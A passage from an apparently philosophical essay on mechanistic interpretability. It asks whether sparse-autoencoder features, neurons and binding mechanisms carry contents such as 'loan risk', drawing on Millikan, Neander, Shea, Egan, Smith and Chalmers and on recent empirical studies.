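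Neander and Millikan can each give a definite answer about the frog, but others prefer a compromise. Nicholas Agar thinks the signal means "small, dark, moving food", which includes all the properties that mattered. Manolo Martínez thinks it refers to the natural kind that explains why those properties go together, so it means something like "fly". Karl Bergman accepts that the content is indeterminate and compares this to ordinary vagueness. Shea also accepts some indeterminacy. The machine's record of where the charger is could equally represent "the location of something worth reaching", since nothing this simple machine does or encounters separates the two.

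In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte proposes settling the matter by asking which content fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because it leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving. This method is better than consulting intuitions about frogs, but it may not yield a single answer. An explanation of how the frog picks out a target needs the content "small, dark and moving", while an explanation of why the response helped frogs to survive needs "food". A feature label can likewise fail to distinguish what in the input activates the feature from why training kept it.

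### How training could supply a function

Neural networks don't have ancestors as frogs do, but many teleosemantic theories allow learning to create functions. The version of the loan model that counts the word "default" shows how this might work. Let *r* = *u* × *n*, where *n* is the number of times the word appears and *u* is a weight that training can change. The model converts the margin into a probability of approval, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−margin). For each past applicant, training penalises the model by −ln *p* if she repaid and −ln(1 − *p*) if she defaulted.

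Training by gradient descent changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the penalty. Since *r* enters the margin with a coefficient of −1.5, one applicant's file changes *u* by

1.5 × *η* × (*p* − *y*) × *n*,

where *η* is the size of the step and *y* is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if she defaulted.

Suppose that *η* is 0.1, *p* is 0.5 and the word appears twice. The file then raises *u* by 0.15 if the applicant defaulted and lowers it by 0.15 if she repaid. If three in four such applicants default, the increases outweigh the decreases. With incomes equal and the other weights fixed, *u* rises until *p* for these files falls to 0.25, the proportion who repay. The weight reaches its final value because refusing people with this word in their files helped the model avoid bad loans. That explanation has the same form as the one about frogs and food.

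If the decision did not depend on *r*, the coefficient would be zero instead of −1.5, and *u* would never change, however closely *r* correlated with risk. This kind of training therefore gives no function to a pattern that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output.

Gradient descent adjusts one network instead of selecting among many competitors, as natural selection does. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some items and not others, even if nothing reproduces. Shea's theory does not depend on the comparison with evolution, because it treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions.

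Chatbots are trained in several stages, each of which could create functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that fine-tuning on human preferences can create them, and that the initial training on text can too in limited domains. Whether these functions concern the world or only text is a separate dispute.

### What word embeddings represent

The most detailed attempt to apply Millikan's theory to a language technology concerns word embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use in place of words. According to *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019), any network that takes words as input has to embed them, and the embeddings contain the information about words that has proved useful for the network's task.

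Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), analyses one algorithm for producing them. An earlier talk on the project at Umeå University used Word2Vec, an influential method from 2013 that has neither the attention mechanism nor the fine-tuning of a modern chatbot. One form of Word2Vec, called Skip-gram, learns by predicting which words appear near a given word. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that its updates combine a pull and a push. For two words that occur together, such as "loan" and "mortgage", an update has roughly this form:

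new vector for "loan" = old vector for "loan" + (1 − *p*) × vector for "mortgage" − average vector of random words + further terms

Here *p* is the probability the model already gives, starting from "mortgage", to a third word that occurs near both "mortgage" and "loan", such as "bank". The update pulls "loan" towards "mortgage", most strongly when *p* is low, and pushes it away from words in general. It depends entirely on which words occur near which, so it is unaffected by whether anyone repaid a loan.

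Mallory concludes that the descriptive content of an embedding consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears. The network uses the vector for "loan" to predict nearby words, and it succeeds when the vector matches the words that tend to appear near "loan". On this account, the vector does not describe loans, even though its nearest neighbours are the vectors of words about lending.

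Mallory also argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. A shout of "Fire!", for example, both reports a fire and tells people to leave. An embedding records that a word has had certain neighbours, and it plausibly plays its directive role by leading the rest of the network to predict them. Embeddings also meet Millikan's requirement for a systematic rule. A change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in the contexts they represent, just as a change in the angle of a bee's dance corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar.

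Finally, Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. A direction that separates "loan" and "debt" from "gift" would need its own analysis, because a researcher could not simply assign it the content of the whole vector. The results also depend on the training task. If a bank trained its embeddings from scratch to predict repayment, they would persist because of a different effect, and a theory based on function could assign them a different content.

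### Identical networks with different pasts

Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, would talk and act like Davidson but would have no evolutionary or personal history. The standard teleosemantic theories tie content to history, so they have the strange consequence that Swampman's brain states would be about nothing.

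Suppose a bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, an archive trains another to find files containing the word "default", and by chance the two networks end up with identical weights. Every probe, ablation and steering experiment would give the same result on both. On this view, the same feature may still have the function of indicating risk in the bank's network and a word in the archive's. Researchers would need the training records to discover this difference, because examining the networks would not reveal it.

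Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are mistaken. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H₂O, but it can't, because water is H₂O. Likewise, if content depends on history, Swampman has none, even if he seems to have it. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already have good grounds for thinking that content depends on history.

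Shea imagines two monkeys that come into existence by chance. One reaches for grapes accurately, while the other always grasps 15 degrees to the right. At first, he argues, nothing makes one right and the other wrong, so there is no success or failure for representations to explain. Once the accurate monkey has fed itself for a while, reaching grapes has helped keep it alive and reinforce the habit, and its internal states start to have content.

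This makes the consequence easier to accept for animals than for most networks. Developers often fix a network's weights before people use it, so it does not learn from its decisions, and Shea allows survival to create functions only in organisms. A network that came into existence by chance, with fixed weights, could assess loan applications for years and still acquire a function only from the people who used it.

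### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that people's intentions should determine the contents of AI systems' states. A system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

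Extending this to a feature inside the network is harder, because engineers do not design features individually and may not know that they exist. Clint Hurshman has argued that, for this reason, the parts of opaque networks lack functions based on intentions. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contributed to that purpose by forming plates, so forming plates was the minerals' function. By the same reasoning, the function of a network component is whatever it does that contributes to the system's purpose.

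The proposal allows for error, since a component can fail to make its contribution. The abstract also claims that the proposal is more relevant to interpretability researchers, who want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use a model for. Training may have stabilised the model's parts for something else.

A defender of etiological functions can reply that present use does not explain why a component exists. The history of changes to *u* can explain why *r* responds to the word "default", but the bank's purpose in deploying the loan model cannot. Shea similarly says that functions that depend on future benefits cannot straightforwardly explain why a system behaves as it does. He accepts functions that come from human design, but points out that they depend on the designers' own mental states and so cannot explain where content originally comes from. That limitation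 matters less if the aim is only to interpret artefacts.

The same thing can have both kinds of function. In Shea's example, someone uses a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark, which gives the animal a new function alongside those it evolved. But present use is a doubtful guide to what a model considered. If the bank sold its model to the archive, the content of *r* could change without any change in the network. The bank's purpose determines what the bank needs *r* to indicate, and a report on the model's reasons should not depend on that alone.

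The concrete example also leaves the frog's problem unsolved. The minerals in the concrete had one obvious way of contributing, but *r* helps the bank both by counting a word and by carrying information about risk. The definition does not settle which of these is its function.

### What "loan risk" would mean

Suppose the bank trained the word-counting model on whether past borrowers repaid, and the word "default" usually appeared in a file because the borrower had defaulted before. The table applies each account to two applicants from the original example, the safe one whose form mentions a "default repayment date" and the risky one whose employer is closing and whose file lacks the word.

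| Account | Likely content of *r* | Safe borrower, *r* = 1.6 | Risky borrower, *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Level of default risk | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neander | Earlier defaults | Wrong | Right |
| Shea | Level of default risk | Wrong | Wrong |
| Deployment functions | Level of default risk, if that is how *r* helps the bank | Wrong | Wrong |

On Millikan's theory, the feature means loan risk, because refusing people reduces the penalty only if they are likely enough to default. Shea's theory gives the same answer, because the feature's correlation with risk explains the model's success most directly. Neander developed her theory for perception, and extending it to loans is speculative. On her theory, a future default cannot be the content because it cannot cause anything in the network today, but earlier defaults can be, because they caused the word to appear in the files and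 the network responded to them by responding to the word. Her theory would therefore support the label "has defaulted before" rather than "loan risk".

The first three rows would change if the bank had trained the model to copy its officers' past decisions. A refusal would then reduce the penalty whenever an officer would have refused, whether or not the applicant was a poor risk. On Millikan's theory, *r* would represent how likely an officer was to refuse. If officers had routinely refused safe applicants from one part of town, a high value of *r* for such an applicant would be correct, and "loan risk" would be the wrong label even if *r* followed risk closely for all other applicants.

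## The view that labels are researchers' descriptions, not the network's contents

Millikan, Neander and Shea disagree about what *r* represents, but they all think it represents something and that a correct label names it. A more sceptical view is that labels are only researchers' descriptions. This view has a modest and a strong version.

The modest version of this view holds that the network may compute with different directions from the ones an SAE finds, because the SAE divides activations to suit its own training objective. "Loan risk" could then be a good name for something that exists only in the SAE's division. Experiments can test this. The strong version holds that even if researchers found exactly the right units, the words they attached to them would serve the investigator's purposes. It rests on an argument about what explanations in cognitive science need.

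### Egan's deflationary account of content

The philosopher Frances Egan developed that argument. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. The theory describes a mechanism that takes an array of light intensities from the eye, blurs it, and marks the places where the intensity changes most sharply. This part of the theory specifies a mathematical function from one set of numbers to another. Scientists then add that the marks represent the edges of objects.

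Egan argues that this addition is not part of the theory proper. Suppose the same mechanism belonged to a creature whose surroundings contained many sharp shadows and few visible edges. It would compute the same function in the same way, but its marks would not correspond to edges. So the mathematics identifies the mechanism and explains how it works, and Egan calls the everyday content a gloss.

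Her other reason is that scientists choose the gloss to suit what they want to explain. The marks correlate with changes in the light at the retina as well as with edges, and Egan doubts that any causal, statistical or historical relation singles out the content scientists assign. On this account, nobody has to decide whether the frog's signal means "food" or "small, dark and moving", because a biologist can use either, depending on the question.

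A gloss is still useful because people wanted to know how we see objects, and a function from numbers to numbers doesn't obviously answer that until someone connects the marks with edges. The gloss also lets us count some marks as errors. If the task is to find edges, a mark produced by a shadow is a mistake. Egan accepts that the internal states are real and cause behaviour, but denies only that they have everyday contents independently of anyone's explanatory interests.

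For the word-counting loan model, the theory proper would be two formulas that together predict every decision the model will make, *r* = 0.8*n* and margin = 1.2 + 0.8*a* − 1.5*r*, where *n* is the number of times "default" appears. "Loan risk" would be a gloss that explains why a bank might want such a model. Egan's account also accommodates the bank and the archive that end up with identical networks, because one theory covers both and each owner can add the gloss it needs. But if "risk" is a gloss, "the model refused her because of her risk" only relates the model's arithmetic to the bank's concerns and doesn't report a content that the model acted on.

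Language models fit this picture less well than Marr's theory does, because researchers know all the arithmetic in a language model but have no short statement of what it computes. Labels therefore often have to stand in for the theory that Egan's gloss is supposed to accompany. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more realist position, arguing that networks which generalise contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations.

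This definition rules out explanations that only reproduce a network's outputs. Egan could still accept it, because it compares numbers with numbers. The formula *r* = 0.8*n* gives the right intermediate value for every file, whether or not anyone calls *r* a measure of risk.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reached a related conclusion in 2024. He accepted that networks represent some properties as directions, but he criticized a stronger assumption that he found behind much SAE research, which he called the strong feature hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, everything a network does consists of operations on such directions, and each direction stands for one thing that people can understand. If this were true, a complete catalogue of features would fully describe the network, and safety researchers could search it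 for dangerous features.

Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that the catalogue could list. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, and nothing determines whether a network should have a feature for one or both. A longer catalogue also doesn't guarantee more understanding. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one direction for each piece of text in its training data and rebuild everything perfectly without revealing any general pattern.

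Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, a researcher who labels features by reading the passages that activate them would be baffled by it or give it a misleading name.

Smith's most general objection is that the hypothesis postpones the explanation. If a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still need to know how Arabic activates that feature. Another feature might explain it, but at some point the network has to do something without first representing what it is doing. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident that the hypothesis was wrong.

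*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a substantial shift by Anthropic's interpretability team over the past year, away from its long-term aim of decomposing networks into interpretable components. The team gave practical reasons, chiefly the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change doesn't show that Smith was right.

### Rules that no part of a system encodes

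Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of tacit representation. In Dennett's example, a programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true and useful to an opponent, but no line of the program is about bringing the queen out early. The tendency results from many other rules working together.

A loan model could also have a tacit rule. Suppose it stores 1,000 past files, finds the 20 most similar to a new applicant's, and refuses the loan if more than five of those borrowers defaulted. If seasonal workers defaulted often in the past, the model will refuse most seasonal workers who apply. It behaves as if it followed the rule "seasonal workers are poor risks", but no stored file contains that rule, and deleting any one file would barely affect the tendency. Someone who searched the model for a feature with that label would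 find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have this bias.

Smith's example is AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses one move over another because the search found better positions further on, some variable must record the chosen move, but there may be none that records the reason. A feature can be easy to find and label because it holds the result of a computation, even though the reasons for that result are spread across the process.

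A network could still represent risk explicitly. Smith thinks searching for features is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but he objects to treating the search as a guarantee that nothing else is there.

### Whether SAEs find the network's own units

If SAEs uncovered the units a network computes with, researchers should find much the same features whatever settings they chose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing SAEs of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

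The researchers used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2, with 16,384 and 32,768. They moved features one at a time from a bigger SAE into a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then rebuilt the activations. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

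Earlier researchers had seen features split in larger SAEs. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three narrower ones. Leask and colleagues found that features also combine in larger SAEs. They illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one could learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

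SAE training favours features for combinations, such as "blue square", over separate features for colour and shape. Suppose the network represents a blue square as *d*₁ + *d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are perpendicular directions of length one for "blue" and "square". The training penalty adds up the amounts of the features used. Using the two separate features, each in an amount of 1, gives a penalty of 2. Using a single "blue square" feature that points along (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/√2 gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so the SAE lowers the penalty by merging two things that the network represents separately.

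Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". A bank could likewise find a "loan risk" feature in one SAE and separate features for risky students and risky builders in a larger one. It would then have no way to tell which division the model uses.

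Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the size fixed and changed only the random numbers with which training begins. An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which the SAE uses for rebuilding. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both kinds of direction led to the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

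Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

A feature can have a clear label and still not recur in another SAE. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when the feature was active. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE pointed in a nearly perpendicular direction and had a vague description about characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions. An older type of SAE was more consistent, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that SAEs shared over 90% of their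 features.

The instability may be less serious than these percentages suggest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstructing activations or to prediction, and that they lie in subspaces that recur. Two surveyors might likewise map the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Their maps would agree about the field, even though the axes are only each surveyor's way of describing it.

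Standard scores can miss this problem. In one comparison on Gemma 2, Ghosh and colleagues used a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was only slightly worse than the reference at preserving the model's predictions.

### Comparisons with random features

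Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE would score if it had learned very little. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

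In real models nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues handicapped SAEs instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another the encoder directions. A third version let the decoder directions move during training but kept each within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. Their headline scores were:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
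|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores for explained variance and changing facts come from the third version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training pushes it towards, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. The strictly random versions did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring at most 0.63 at changing facts, though random decoder directions matched full training in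 one test of detecting concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a conclusion about SAEs. But the results show that a feature can be described accurately without being one of the network's own units. Among 73,728 features, some will match a human concept by chance.

Averages over features can also hide which features are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs and report in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the features that account for the largest share of activation are harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. These features are the most likely to appear in an explanation of a decision.

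### The return to neurons

The modest view would lose much of this support if researchers could use neurons instead, because a network's neurons don't depend on an SAE's size or random starting point. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

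In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for this. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two half-neurons. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of half-neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons that start with one trigger and add related ones as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. These triggers look arbitrary unless one knows the order in which the neuron learned them. He says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, and he advises against relying on a single score.

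Other researchers support parts of his case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. In a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model's layers, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

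inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose about twentyfold between the smallest Gemma 3 model and the largest, so an explanation of one decision could still involve a great many neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models.

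In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

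One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture if one considers only when it is active. An automated description of its activity doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, a method that translates a vector inside a model into the words it tends to promote. The J-lens averages over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and they built a version that filters out much of it. So the units come from the network, but researchers still need a fallible tool to put them into words.

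If these findings hold up, they again support the idea that networks have units of their own that people can study. The strong feature hypothesis could still be false, because a network with perfectly legible neurons could still follow tacit rules. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. The findings are also consistent with Egan's position, since she never doubted that the mechanism has real parts. Whether "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" make up one job is a question about how to describe the neuron, and Cammarata's 90% depends on many such decisions.

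### Why some labels predict new behaviour

Anyone who holds the strong view has to explain how a label can be only a researcher's description and still be used to make successful predictions. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with British Columbia ones, the model answered "Victoria", as one would expect from the labels. If the labels were arbitrary, that match would be a remarkable coincidence.

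Egan's account doesn't make labels arbitrary. People call one bead on an abacus "ten", although nothing in the wood is about the number. The name lets them predict the result of a sum nobody has tried on that abacus, because the rules for moving beads preserve the structure of arithmetic. Someone counting sheep can call the same bead "ten sheep" and someone counting coins can call it "ten coins", and both will predict correctly. Everyone who uses the abacus has to follow the same arithmetic, but what the beads count depends on the use.

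On this reading, the swap worked because the network's internal states for places are related in ways that match how places relate to their capitals. A researcher can translate the states into place names, reason about geography and translate the answer back. A realist will reply that no one keeps the network's states matched to Canadian provinces the way people keep an abacus matched to their sheep. The match came from training on text about the world, and explaining it requires mentioning the provinces. I find this persuasive about where the match came from, but it doesn't show that the content plays a further part in how the network works now.

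Labels that predict what the network will do are harder to dismiss than labels that only predict when a feature will be active. The descriptions in the random baselines did only the latter, which is weak evidence about the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training. This is good evidence against the idea that any convenient label would do.

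We can therefore choose between some labels by testing their predictions. The safe applicant's form twice mentions a "default repayment date". If *r* measured her risk of default, the model would approve the loan. The model refuses it, as the label "appearances of the word 'default'" predicts. The bank can't defend the label "loan risk" here by saying that all labels are glosses and this one suits its purposes.

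Other choices of label make no difference to any prediction. Suppose a better model correctly calculated the applicant's probability of default for every file anyone could construct. One researcher might call its feature "probability of default" and another "expected share of similar borrowers who will default". No experiment on the model would give a reason to prefer either label, and Egan's advice to choose the one that suits the question seems right. With either label, the bank would still need to show that the model counted that number against the loan.

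## The view that considerations belong to the whole system

To show that a model counted something against a loan, the bank has to say what it was. A consideration against an applicant is a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as that she has missed three payments. "Missed payments" is only a topic. On a standard view, propositions consist of concepts, and a feature labelled "missed payments" looks more like one concept than a whole proposition.

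Some philosophers hold that beliefs, aims and considerations belong to a system as a whole. On their view, a consideration cannot be found in one part of a network, just as a company's reputation cannot be found in one of its offices.

### Two applicants in one file

Suppose Ana and Ben are in the same file and the bank will lend to only one of them. In one version of the file, Ana has missed three payments and Ben has always paid on time. In another version, their records are the other way round. The features "Ana", "Ben", "missed payments" and "paid on time" are active in both cases, so a list of active features doesn't tell anyone who should get the loan. Adding up the features' directions doesn't help either, because the order of a sum makes no difference:

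*Ana* + *missed payments* + *Ben* + *paid on time* = *Ana* + *paid on time* + *Ben* + *missed payments*

This is the binding problem: how a system records which properties go with which things. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that it limits what neural networks can express. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts the proposed solutions into those that use matrices, tensors or references from one token to another. With matrices, for example, a network could multiply everything about Ana by a matrix *A* and everything about Ben by a matrix *B*, then add the results. The sum for one file, *A*(*missed payments*) + *B*(*paid on time*), would usually differ from the sum for the other, *A*(*paid on time*) + *B*(*missed payments*). But "missed payments" would then have a different direction for each applicant, and a researcher who knew only Ana's would overlook Ben's.

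The same concepts can make up opposite propositions. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers argues that researchers should try to find a system's propositional attitudes. These are attitudes toward a proposition, such as belief, desire, intention, supposition and credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The attitude matters as much as the proposition. For example, a system may believe that banks often deny loans to a certain group, or it may have that as a goal.

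Attitudes can be occurrent (active now) or dispositional (stored and ready for use). Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but only dispositionally. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones. So a loan model's judgment that Ana has missed three payments would be in its activations, while a general belief that people who miss payments are poor risks would be in its weights. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows for generalized attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

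His central challenge for the field is to build a tool for thought logging, which would record a system's attitudes as they change. His example log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The log could not be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so he suggests recording only occurrent or important attitudes. He also describes reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. The bank needs those links to explain a refusal.

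No existing method produces such a log, though causal tracing comes close to finding single beliefs. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupt the activations for the tower's name so that the model stops answering "Paris", and then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which bring the answer back. By altering the layer they found, researchers made a model put the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so Chalmers doubts that the method finds a robust representation of the fact. Causal tracing also tests only one fact at a time, and researchers have to choose it in advance.

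Probes can be trained on whole propositions, such as whether a given square in Othello is black. However, they need examples for which researchers already know the truth, and it isn't obvious how to extend them from beliefs to goals. SAEs don't need such examples, so they are better suited to logging, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions, and sometimes not even concepts. A "sycophancy" feature may be active whenever a model flatters someone, but a person can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy, and perhaps a model can too.

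Chalmers turns to philosophical theories of what gives mental states their content to get from mechanisms to attitudes. Like Harding's criteria, most of these theories appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Chalmers thinks information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use-based theories work better for these concepts but often don't determine a single content, so theorists increasingly combine the two approaches. One well-known principle about use is that a system desires an outcome, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

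### Radical interpretation

That principle defines desires in terms of beliefs, so applying it to a system requires assumptions about what the system believes. In 1973 Donald Davidson proposed working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, from behaviour alone. He called this radical interpretation, because the interpreter starts without knowing any of them. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and has to "solve for the rest".

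Suppose the loan model refuses Ana. It may have judged her a poor risk and aimed to get the bank's money back, or it may have judged her a good risk and aimed to keep money away from good risks. If the model then lends to Ben, who has always paid on time, that counts against the second interpretation. Someone could still defend it by claiming that the model takes Ben for a poor risk despite his record. Interpreters rule out such claims by assuming that a system mostly believes what its evidence supports, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

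Many philosophers treat interpreting someone's behaviour only as a way of finding out what that person thinks. Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, make the stronger claim that having a belief or desire just is behaving in a way that the best overall interpretation explains by citing that belief or desire.

The approach needs plenty of behaviour to interpret. The toy loan model only approves and refuses. When it refuses the safe applicant whose form mentions a "default repayment date", an interpreter could explain this by supposing that the model believes she has defaulted before, but nothing else the model does could confirm or refute that. A chatbot provides much more behaviour to interpret, because the bank can ask it who missed payments, have it calculate what Ana owes, or tell it that the payments arrived after all and see whether its decision changes.

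On this view, an active feature is not sufficient for a consideration. The "missed payments" feature might be strongly active while the model reports that Ana owes nothing, recommends her for a larger loan and praises her record. The best interpretation would then be that the model does not think she missed any payments. A feature isn't necessary either. The lender that compares applicants with past files has only a tacit rule about seasonal workers, but it counted seasonal work against people if that interpretation makes the most sense of its decisions, answers and letters.

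Internal evidence still matters, but how much depends on the version of the view. For Davidson, a feature could help only in predicting behaviour nobody has observed yet, such as how the model would treat an unusual file. For Lewis, the interpretation has to fit internal facts too. Chalmers proposes a computational version, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment.

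### Features that carry whole propositions

A single feature can sometimes represent a whole proposition. The oil light on a dashboard means that this car is low on oil because it is wired to this car, even though the light doesn't name the car. Similarly, if a model only processes one applicant at a time, a "missed payments" feature could mean that this applicant has missed payments. Chalmers allows that some SAE features may represent propositions, and mentions one that reportedly encodes that some code is unsafe. Hornischer and Leitgeb's reasons vectors also connect single neurons to propositions, although the researcher chooses the propositions.

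Not every proposition can have its own feature. A file on 20 applicants, each of whom might have any of 50 properties, allows 1,000 propositions. These require only 70 concepts, one for each applicant and one for each property. Language models combine concepts, so they don't need a separate feature for each proposition.

### How language models keep track of who did what

Feng and Steinhardt gave an early account of how they do it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They found that a model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the activations of things that belong together. In the loan file, the activations would look roughly like this:

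- for "Ana": *Ana* + tag 1
- for her record: *missed payments* + tag 1
- for "Ben": *Ben* + tag 2
- for his record: *paid on time* + tag 2

To answer a question about Ana, the model finds the record whose tag matches the one on her name. When researchers swap the tags on Ana's and Ben's names and change nothing else, the model answers as if each had the other's record.

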